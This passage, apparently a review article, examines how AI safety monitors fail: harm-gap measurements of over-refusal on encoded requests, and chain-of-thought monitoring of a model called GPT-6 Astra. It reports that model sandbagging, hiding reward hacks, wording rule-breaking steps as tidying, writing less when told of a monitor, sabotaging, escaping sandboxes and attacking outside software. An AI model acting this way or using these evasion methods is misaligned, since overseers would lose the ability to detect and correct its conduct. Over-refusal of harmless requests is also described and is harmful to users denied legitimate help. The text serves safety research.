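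The proof shows that such a case can exist, not that it is common. It concerns harm that is hard to assess from the answer, such as the long-term effects of a complicated business plan. Ball and colleagues say that a monitor is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their separate result for monitors that read only the user's request is closer to current practice, because it applies to monitors that are much faster than the models they protect, as most are. But this result also relies on a specially constructed model.

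A monitor can avoid misses by rejecting everything. Ball and colleagues rule this out by requiring the monitor to accept most innocent requests. Tests of real systems need a similar requirement, but many lack one.

### The harm gap

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, both in plain text and encoded. Their main encoding replaced some letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, and they announced the encoding in a sentence before each request. A person can read such text without a key, so it is closer to altered spelling than to a private code.

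They measured the harm gap:

harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one has a gap of 1. If harm makes no difference to how often it refuses, the gap is 0. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was

0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 in plain text, and

0.99 − 0.99 = 0 when encoded.

| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, plain | Harmless refused, encoded | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, encoded |
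|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Qwen kept a gap of 0.61, so whether a request was harmful still had a large effect on whether Qwen refused it. Yet a test that used only harmful encoded requests would put it slightly behind Llama, at 91% against 99%. A model that understood every request and refused only the harmful ones would score 100% on such a test, but so would a program that refused everything, so the test also needs harmless requests in the same encoding to tell them apart.

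Encoding raised Mistral's refusal rate for harmful requests from 38% to 91%, but it also raised the rate for harmless requests from 1% to 63%. Mistral's result would be the most misleading to someone who saw only the first change, because it looks like a safety improvement.

A test that uses only harmful requests can also miss real progress. Versions of Tülu 3 are available from three stages of its training. Between the first and the last, the encoded harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. Refusals of harmful encoded requests went from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance. Someone who saw only the second result would conclude that training had done nothing or had made the model slightly less safe.

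Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform a request to disguise it. Only one paper reported how often harmless requests disguised in the same way were flagged as unsafe.

### Refusing text that a model can read

Llama's gap of zero means that it refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, even though it could read most of the text. In a separate check, all four models could restate between 88% and 98% of the requests written in look-alike letters. Llama's result resembles the dilemma in the umbrella example but has a different cause.

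Much of this came from the sentence announcing an encoding. When Zhang and colleagues kept that sentence but left the request in plain text, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 10% without the sentence. The sentence made almost no difference to Qwen, whose smaller loss came from the altered letters.

A second encoding, which used bold letters from a mathematical alphabet, gave different results. The gap was 0.18 for Llama and 0.77 for Qwen. Mistral couldn't read this encoding and refused all 200 requests. This is much closer to the theoretical case, since Mistral had no means of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To distinguish them, Mistral would first need some way to decode the text, whereas Llama needs to make better use of text it can already read.

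The study counted replies as "refused" even if they were irrelevant or merely repeated the request. Of Llama's 200 replies to requests in look-alike letters, 37 were repeats. Leaving out the repeats changed the gap by only 0.002, so they don't explain the result, but they do mean that the 99% figure isn't a measure of deliberate caution.

How far the results extend to larger models is unknown. Only the look-alike letters gave usable results for all four models, and the results for the bold letters show how much can depend on the encoding. With 100 requests per condition, small differences such as Mistral's loss of 0.09 may be due to chance, but Llama's fall from 0.82 to zero is far too large for that.

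### Separate monitors made the opposite error

The four models were deciding whether to answer, which is a different task from monitoring another model. A companion study with the same lead author, *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested two separate monitors, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the same kinds of request in 19 encodings.

On genuine ciphers, neither monitor blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests, so each monitor's harm gap was at most 0.02. This is about as poor as Llama's gap, but Llama refused nearly everything, while the monitors let nearly everything through. These are the only two choices under Glukhov and colleagues' argument. The study found little sign that either monitor blocked text merely for looking encoded.

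The monitors caught many requests in milder disguises, but not consistently. When the requests were written in one set of wide letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful ones and WildGuard blocked none. WildGuard also blocked 45 of 100 harmless requests in plain text, so a high block rate on encoded requests would be weak evidence that it had interpreted them correctly.

The monitors missed some harmful requests even though they seem to have had the information they needed. When invisible characters separated the letters, a probe of the monitors' activations detected harmful content in about 7 or 8 of every 100 harmful requests that they nevertheless passed as safe. The probe shows that the information was present, but not that the monitors could have used it to reach a verdict. For the ciphers, the probe wasn't reliable enough to show whether the monitors had understood anything.

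### Blocking whatever the monitor can't read

If a monitor can't read a text, it may be sensible to block it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this, but they mention the main argument for it, which is that few legitimate users write in look-alike letters. The argument is good for that encoding because an honest user can retype the question normally, while someone trying to hide a harmful request would reveal it by doing so.

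A rule that blocks any conversation containing text the monitor can't read will block some legitimate ones, and how many depends on how often legitimate conversations contain such text. On a service with a million legitimate conversations a day, the rule would wrongly block 100 if one in 10,000 contained it. That is fewer than the 500 that Anthropic's final system would refuse at its rate of 0.05%. If one in 100 contained it, the rule would block 10,000.

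A broad rule could easily reach the higher figure. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) lists harmless borderline requests, including a pupil's question about a cipher lesson, a request to convert a word to base64 (a standard way of writing data as text) and a question about changing a document's character encoding. Program code and mathematical formulas also look different from ordinary prose.

Filters for strange-looking text have already caused this problem. They typically measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts each successive word. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), one such filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

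These filters also miss attacks that read like normal text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter against instructions hidden in material that Google's Gemini model retrieves for a user. Even with the filter set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless material, a rate the researchers considered high, their best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Most of their attack methods produced natural language, which lacks the high perplexity that the filter detects. Blocking unreadable text would likewise fail to stop a coded message written in ordinary words, such as "Bring an umbrella".

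A narrower rule would decode whatever standard software can decode, judge the plain version and block only text that can't be decoded. Zhang and colleagues cite a system, DecipherGuard, that decodes requests before judging them, which fixes much of the monitors' weakness. This rule should block few of a model's answers, since a model seldom has a good reason to write text that can't be understood from the conversation or decoded with standard software. Encoded reasoning may be harder to rule out, because users don't need to be able to read it.

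At its strictest, a developer could allow only answers built from templates approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this for systems with a narrow job, such as an email assistant. An encrypted answer would almost never match an approved template. But the method also excludes most of the harmless answers a general model could give, and if inputs are restricted in the same way, the model becomes little more than a lookup table.

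Rules based on appearance may do the most harm to people whose work involves suspicious material. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which teams defended computer systems. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse legitimate requests when they contained attackers' vocabulary, and they refused more often when defenders said they had authorisation. The requests weren't necessarily encoded, but security staff also have to work out what encoded commands in malicious software do, and a rule against unreadable text would stop them from getting a model's help.

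## Monitors that read a model's chain of thought

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought (CoT) can miss important reasoning because the text doesn't contain it. The model may leave that reasoning out, or it may not need to write it down. If the model used a private code instead, the reasoning would still be in the text, and anyone with the key could read it. During 2026, developers and government testers found much more evidence of missing reasoning than of secret codes.

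### What the reasoning adds

Suppose a developer tests whether a model knows enough to help with a dangerous task, and the model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. It may not have known the other 40 answers, or it may have known 15 of them and answered wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A monitor that reads only the answers can't distinguish these cases, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. A monitor that also reads the chain of thought might find a sentence in which the model says it will answer a question wrongly.

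According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, a monitor that sees a model's actions without seeing its reasoning should be able to flag many highly destructive acts. It would struggle with subtler misconduct, such as sandbagging or deliberately poor work on safety research.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps monitors catch it when it tries to complete a side task unnoticed. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points (METR, 2026). The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out the useful parts. Monitors also caught it very often without seeing its reasoning, so there was little room for improvement.

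A CoT can be useful even if it doesn't completely or accurately describe how the model works. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that a CoT is useful in practice if it lets an observer identify particular things about the model's behaviour. For example, a CoT might skip most of the steps in a calculation and still show that the model plans to delete a log.

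OpenAI scores its monitors in a way that penalises both kinds of error:

score = share of misconduct flagged × share of innocent runs passed

A monitor that flags 90% of misconduct and passes 80% of innocent runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, whereas a model that refuses every encoded request can still look good.

### Training against the monitor

In 2025, OpenAI trained a model that cheated on programming tasks, penalising it when a monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about its intentions. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward, so it can produce evasion that nobody intended. Here, a run that cheated without saying so in its reasoning earned more than one that cheated and admitted it.

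Google has since reported a similar effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It ran a small training run, unconnected with any production model, that put pressure on the reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

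If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned then went from

100 × (1 − 0.112) ≈ 89 to 126 × (1 − 0.364) ≈ 80.

A monitor that caught every mention of hacking would have shown hacking falling by about 10% when it had risen by a quarter. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have been even further off. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model mentioned its hacks about equally often throughout, so the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause of the discrepancy.

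Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the reasoning of some released models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably hadn't had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reached a similar conclusion, though its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models.

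The worry was already widespread in 2025. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in CoT monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist was one of the paper's many co-authors when an OpenAI model had become the main example.

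### March 2026: models that couldn't control their reasoning

Training aside, a model might change its reasoning because it knows that a monitor is reading it. In March 2026 OpenAI tested whether models can control their reasoning in this way. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought (CoT), such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. CoT controllability, the share of reasoning texts that obey the instruction, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the 13 models tested.

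The models usually interpreted their instructions correctly. Their reasoning often included remarks that they were failing to follow them, but the failures continued. Telling the models about a monitor raised compliance only slightly. An automated search found prompts that worked better, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. Larger models did somewhat better, and all did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on maths problems cut controllability by more than a factor of ten.

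OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it called the test a proxy. Leaving one plan out of the reasoning is a different skill from following a rule about every letter, and may well be easier.

The low scores may also have reflected a lack of training. In April, METR (2026) fine-tuned open models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions, and compliance rose meaningfully. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before OpenAI's test existed, controlled its reasoning better than any model available in the autumn. If so, the March ceiling of 15.4% applied only to the 13 models OpenAI had chosen, and at least one leading developer already had a model well above it.

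### September 2026: GPT-6 Astra

The results for GPT-6 Astra were very different from those in March. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra obeyed the instruction in 60.9% of CoTs between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

The controllability scores of 15.4% in March and 60.9% in September are not directly comparable. The March scores covered reasoning of all lengths on five benchmarks, including programming and the use of software tools. The September scores cover one range of lengths on three sets of questions, though OpenAI found that results on these sets closely track the full suite. Length has a large effect. A model with a 95% chance of obeying a rule in each sentence, independently of the others, gets through ten sentences without a slip about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but through 50 only about 8%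 of the time.

The comparison between Astra and Sol is much more reliable because OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. Astra's advantage also appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight kinds of instruction. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests for the card and also found an advantage for Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
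| Obeyed instructions about its CoT (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed instructions about its CoT (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Sol scored 16.1% in one controllability test and 48% in the other, so a single score means little without the test that produced it.

The last row may help to explain the other two, because reasoning is easy to control when the model doesn't need it to reach the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked a history question and had to think about anything except the question. It described a sunlit desk, then gave the right answer, probably from memory. OpenAI found that controllability and the ability to work without a CoT had risen together. But Astra could also follow complicated rules through very long CoTs, so unnecessary reasoning is unlikely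 to be the whole explanation.

A more direct test is whether a monitor can work out what Astra did when nobody has asked it to hide anything. At most chain-of-thought lengths, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly empty. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more.

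In some tests, the problem was how the model worded its chain of thought. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a restriction, Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as a way past the restriction, while Astra often described the same sort of step as ordinary tidying of the code. The monitor missed more of Astra's cases, even among short CoTs of equal length. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes much of the gap to where the monitor drew the line. Still, a euphemism is a kind of paraphrase, and Astra's seems to have worked to some extent on a monitor built from a current language model.

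A few chains of thought were more misleading than vague. In one set of health questions, OpenAI changed something in the prompt and Astra's answers shifted. In its chain of thought, Astra justified the answers with plausible medical reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Longer reasoning didn't fix this.

### With and without instructions to evade

Astra's worst results come from tests in which OpenAI told it to misbehave and avoid detection. These tests measure its ability to do this, not how often it would do so without being told to.

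In one of them, Astra and Sol had to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told them to evade detection, a chain-of-thought monitor designed to detect sandbagging caught nearly all the questions that Sol had deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a similar test with programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures.

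The first stage of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system also did badly, but for a different reason. On the multiple-choice questions, it caught almost no sandbagging by either model, even when nobody had asked the models to hide it. The specialised monitor could find nearly all of Sol's sandbagging from the reasoning alone, so the reasoning contained enough evidence. The everyday monitor probably wasn't set up to detect that kind of misconduct.

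OpenAI also gave Astra ordinary programming work with a secret instruction to sabotage a copy of the company's own systems. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the chain of thought, particularly when it reasoned briefly. Longer reasoning seems to have given it more chances to reveal its secret task by mistake, at least in a related test where the model had to escape from a restricted environment.

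Telling Astra about a monitor sometimes changed its behaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI ordered it to attack a planted target because it rarely chose to attack on its own. OpenAI never asked it to hide the attack. The CoT monitor caught every successful attack when the instructions didn't mention monitoring. When they said that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning. Mentioning monitoring had no such effect in the sandbagging test.

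When asked, Astra could make its reasoning less revealing than usual, but not more. That is mildly reassuring for tests of monitorability, since a model that can't exaggerate its openness has fewer ways to get a good result it doesn't deserve. It could still write normally during tests and become less open later.

Some misconduct happened without any instruction. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. When the rules prohibited internet use more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning before exceeding them, so a CoT monitor would have had plenty of relevant text to examine. Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI couldn't tell how much that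 affected its behaviour.

OpenAI estimates everyday misconduct by replaying its employees' past programming tasks. Over 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better behaved, but it identified the misconduct by judging the model's CoT, and Astra's CoTs reveal less. The two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was

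34 / 73 ≈ 47%

of its catch rate for Sol. Other tests avoid this problem by checking what the model did. Without an order to attack the planted target, Astra never did so, while Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra's better behaviour is therefore probably real, at least in tests. How far it extends to ordinary use is less certain, because in the replayed tasks Astra showed awareness that it might be in a test more than three times as often as Sol.

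### Encoded, omitted and unwritten reasoning

A decoder can help with encoded reasoning, at least in principle. It can't help when a model leaves its motive out of the reasoning it writes, or does the work internally and writes nothing. Similarly, an auditor who learns an accountant's shorthand still can't recover a sum the accountant did in her head or a payment she decided not to record.

OpenAI tested for encoded reasoning by having the models secretly solve maths problems while doing a programming task. The models needed to reason in writing to solve these problems, so Astra should have succeeded if it could hide real reasoning inside text that seemed to be about programming. Neither Astra nor Sol solved the problems without detection, and a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught Astra every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct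 that a model can carry out without written reasoning.

That limit is rising. AISI measures it with competition maths problems, rated by how long a person would need to solve them. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve problems rated at 30.9 minutes about half the time, while Sol could do the same only for problems rated at 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that the estimate for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, but the model can still write very little.

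Bayes' rule shows what a monitor loses when the reasoning is missing:

odds of misconduct after reading = odds before reading × P(text | misconduct) / P(text | no misconduct)

If the model would write the same text either way, the fraction is 1 and the monitor gets no information from the text. Ben's umbrella message was also uninformative to a monitor that didn't know the family's code, but that monitor could have learned the code.

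An empty CoT can still be weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves sabotage, and the CoT is empty in 30% of the sabotaged runs and 5% of the others. An empty CoT then raises the chance of sabotage from 0.1% to about 0.6%. A developer that blocked every run with an empty CoT would prevent 30% of the sabotage, but would also block about 166 harmless runs for each sabotaged one. Sending those runs to a more expensive monitor would be more sensible.

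Reasoning can also be hard to read without being in code. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models and uses more unclear phrases. Testers could usually follow it and expected some of the odd phrases to make sense with more context. Outside monitors can't read the full reasoning, because OpenAI gives customers summaries instead. In AISI's tests, as many as 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks, so an outside monitor would have received no record of that reasoning, even though the model had written it out.

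### November 2026: where the decline comes from

OpenAI says in the card that preserving CoT monitorability is a core goal of its research, but Astra became harder to monitor. The company was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it ruled out architecture changes as the reason for the jump in controllability. Unlike in earlier models, controllability had risen markedly during reinforcement learning.

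OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined four possible influences. It used controllability and the ability to work without a chain of thought as stand-ins for monitorability.

Two of the influences affected the ability to work without a CoT. Models that had lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predicted text better, could do more without a CoT, and some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their CoT.

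The finding on reinforcement learning may be compatible with the March result, in which it sharply reduced controllability in a small model trained on maths. The finding suggests that the effect depends on the model and on what the training rewards, so a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning will keep reasoning hard to control.

Lower perplexity would be a more awkward cause of reduced monitorability, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post, gathers evidence for the same link and calls on all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in their models. If the link holds, monitorability will tend to fall as pretraining improves, even when nothing is trying to evade the monitor and there is no faulty reward to correct.

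A model that can work without a CoT has an opportunity to evade the monitor, but it may still write out its reasoning, just as someone who can do long division in her head may still do it on paper. Astra's shorter CoTs in ordinary tests suggest that it does use the ability, but no one has shown how closely ability and use are related in other models.

### December 2026: AISI's results

AISI had predicted some of this. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to oversee. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

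The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026) reports that Astra, without written reasoning, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had previously tested had got beyond problems of about six minutes. September's system card gives a lower estimate for Astra, but both estimates put the increase at roughly seven to nine times.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, which is closer to concealing a plan than writing in lowercase is. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. AISI had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

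Another experiment tested monitors that see only actions. Models had to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, without setting off an alarm. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. An unreleased model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI didn't identify, did so in 32%.

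The 45% leaves out runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs. Undetected escapes therefore made up

(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of the total. It makes sense to exclude refusals when measuring skill at evasion, since a refusal gives the monitor nothing to catch. The 16% is closer to what happened when someone asked this model to escape, but it isn't a forecast for ordinary use either. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model was acting on instructions.

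### Paraphrasing the reasoning

Researchers have proposed paraphrasing as a defence against hidden messages. A second model rewrites the reasoning in different words, and the first model continues from the rewritten version. The rewrite should remove anything that depended on the exact wording while keeping the ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing can also test for hidden messages, because a model that relied on one should do worse after the rewrite.

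Say a model gets 80% of a set of problems right with its own reasoning, 50% with none and 77% with paraphrased reasoning. The share of the benefit that survives is

(77 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 90%.

The other 10% might have depended on a hidden message, or the paraphrasing model might have made mistakes. A developer would have to read examples to find out which. A compressed style like Astra's could make such mistakes more common.

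A single paraphrase may not remove all the hidden information in a text, since the watermarks in Krishna and colleagues' tests often survived one. Hidden reasoning should be more fragile than a watermark, because it has to carry many separate steps, while a watermark only has to be detectable. But a code based on meaning could survive, because a good paraphrase of a message about "the blue folder" will still mention a blue folder.

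Paraphrasing also can't restore reasoning the model never wrote down. OpenAI found plenty of missing reasoning in Astra but no sign of hidden reasoning, so paraphrasing mostly addresses a problem that current models don't seem to have. It may still be worth running as a check in case that changes.

### Training for informative reasoning

A method from October 2026 tries to reverse the loss of information. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a CoT for being informative about the model's own output. They define "informative" through mutual information, which for a given task is

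I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the CoT, Y is the output, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to tamper with a test or leave it alone, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about what it will do. Reading the CoT removes the whole bit if the CoT always reveals the choice, and none of it if the CoT reads the same in both cases.

This kind of training needs neither a monitor nor labels for good and bad behaviour. It avoids the problem OpenAI found in 2025 because it doesn't reward the model for reasoning that looks innocent. Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tried it on three models with reasoning that researchers had made harder to monitor by compressing it, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on artificial documents. The training improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had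 not been degraded.

In theory, the method doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether a person can read the text. Rewriting every CoT in a reversible private code would leave I(C; Y) unchanged. The monitors improved in these experiments, so the models evidently didn't use unreadable code. A developer that used the method on a much more capable model would still need to check that the reasoning stayed readable.

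### Watching the actions

A model can sabotage something without writing about it, but not without acting, so its actions are a useful second signal, as the soundtrack was for the Christchurch video. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor given both the reasoning and the actions missed almost nothing. The same kind of monitor missed nothing in the escape tests and the attacks on the planted target.

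These monitors had an advantage because OpenAI had set them to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's everyday system has to decide which alerts are urgent enough to wake the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering an alert that urgent. In one case, Astra got past even a specialised monitor by placing a forbidden change among genuine work and presenting it as a permitted test.

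In ordinary tests, a monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it usually put them in a conspicuous encoding, while Sol hid them more subtly. In other tests the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. When the monitor saw both reasoning and actions, Astra was still generally harder to monitor than Sol.

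Longer schemes give an action monitor more chances to detect them. In AISI's sandbox tests, monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. If a monitor had a 20% chance of detecting each suspicious step independently, it would catch a two-step escape 36% of the time and a 15-step escape about 96% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁵). Real steps aren't independent, because one convincing excuse can cover several of them.

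The monitor also has to keep up with the model it watches. METR found that when a monitor couldn't see an agent's reasoning, the agent's chance of getting a side task past it seemed to depend on how long a task the agent could handle compared with the monitor. A developer that watches its newest model with an older, cheaper one may therefore miss more side tasks, even if neither model tries to evade anything.

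Sandbagging remains the hard case, because the only visible action is a wrong answer or mediocre work. To detect it, developers may need to look inside the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it didn't specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

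## What the cases share and where they differ

An AI developer can retrain its model, read what the model writes as it works and put probes on its internal activity, while a platform can do none of this to the people who upload pictures. But both have run into many of the same difficulties. The table compares the main cases on the points that affect how easily a detector fails and who suffers from its mistakes.

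| Case | What the detector sees | Needs a stored example? | Who makes the variants | Feedback they get | What a variant costs them | What a false alarm costs others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA on company servers | A code for one picture | Yes | Offenders, and file-sharing services by accident | Little, and each try risks a report | Some picture quality | A reviewer sees a private picture; perhaps a lost account |
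| NeuralHash on phones (never launched) | A code for one photo | Yes | The phone's owner | Unlimited private look-ups | Some picture quality | Nothing until about 30 matches, then review |
| Christchurch video | Codes for the picture, later also the sound | Yes | A coordinated group, ordinary users and broadcasters | Whether an upload goes through | A little editing time | Lost news reports and condemnations |
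| Text moderation | The wording of a post | Word lists do, classifiers don't | Communities that want to keep posting | Whether a post appears, sometimes a score | Readers who don't know the new term | Lost posts, often from people discussing harm |
| Filters for copied text | An output and a store of text | Yes | The model, usually with nobody trying to evade | A blocked word or suggestion | Almost nothing | A different word or a lost suggestion |
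| Anthropic's latest classifiers | The whole conversation and the model's activations | No | A user, through instructions to the model | Whether the answer stops | Often some accuracy | A refused question, mostly in chemistry or biology |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Written reasoning, sometimes also actions | No | The model, through training or instructions | Reward during training, usually none afterwards | Little, unless the task needs written reasoning | Interrupted work and reviewers' time |

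The sharpest division is between filters that match content against stored material and classifiers, and both platforms and AI developers use each kind. Copilot's filter has more in common with PhotoDNA than with Anthropic's classifiers, because it can only detect material that resembles something in its store. A platform's text classifier works much like the small guard models that screen requests to an AI.

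Experience on platforms suggests four predictions about AI monitors. The AI results are already known, which makes the predictions easier to get right, so their accuracy counts for less than it would have if they had been made beforehand.

### Small changes defeat detectors tied to surface form

As predicted, AI filters that match exact wording let through passages that differed from the original by a synonym or a change of layout. Large language models mostly handled misspelled text, which is consistent with the prediction because they depend much less on exact spelling.

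The prediction held, but it is nearly circular, because a detector "tied to surface form" is one whose result changes when the form changes slightly. Someone has to test a monitor on reworded text before they can use the prediction, and that test already shows whether rewording changes the monitor's result.

When a monitor misses altered text, the miss alone doesn't show what needs repair. Zhang and colleagues argue that more training on verdicts might help a guard model that recovers the meaning and still passes the text, but not one that never recovers the meaning. They cite other researchers who designed requests that a small filter can't decipher but the larger model behind it can. These requests got past four commercial systems and fourteen open guard models. Such a filter fails because it lacks computing power, even if it reads well for meaning within its limits.

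### More tries and better feedback raise evasion

This prediction has strong support. On platforms, the share of pictures that evaded PDQ rose from 1% to nearly all when researchers allowed more look-ups and more distortion. Jain and colleagues also say their altered copies varied so much that adding them to the hash list wouldn't be a simple fix.

OpenAI now accounts for the number of tries when it tests whether people can jailbreak GPT-6 Astra. Given n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The score can't rise as n grows, so the useful measure is how steeply it falls.

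A related figure gives an idea of the effect. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting all n would be

0.9979ⁿ,

which is 81% for 100 attempts and 12% for 1,000. The older rate gives only 2% for 100. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests.

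A tester took 30 hours to produce the one serious failure in Anthropic's final system. At 114 attempts an hour, the average pace in the test by Cunningham and colleagues, that is roughly 3,400 attempts, not far from the 5,000 look-ups per picture that Madden and colleagues allowed. The comparison is loose because a bounty attempt reveals much less than a hash look-up, which returns a full code. Still, it suggests that one determined person can make as many attempts as a generous-sounding limit allows.

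Nobody has published a test of these classifiers that varies only the number of tries. The teams that did better than the bounty hunters also had more expertise and better tools, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### A second kind of evidence recovers some misses

According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), the company turned to audio because screen recordings of the Christchurch video were harder to detect. Checking a different signal has mostly worked for AI monitors too. Anthropic's probe and separate classifier did better together than either did alone, and monitors with access to Astra's actions caught nearly all the sabotage that its reasoning did not reveal.

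The result depends on how a developer combines the evidence. Suppose one detector catches 80% of misconduct and another catches 50%. Suppose also that each wrongly flags one innocent item in 1,000 and that their errors are independent.

- Flagging whatever either one detects catches 90% and wrongly flags about two items in 1,000.
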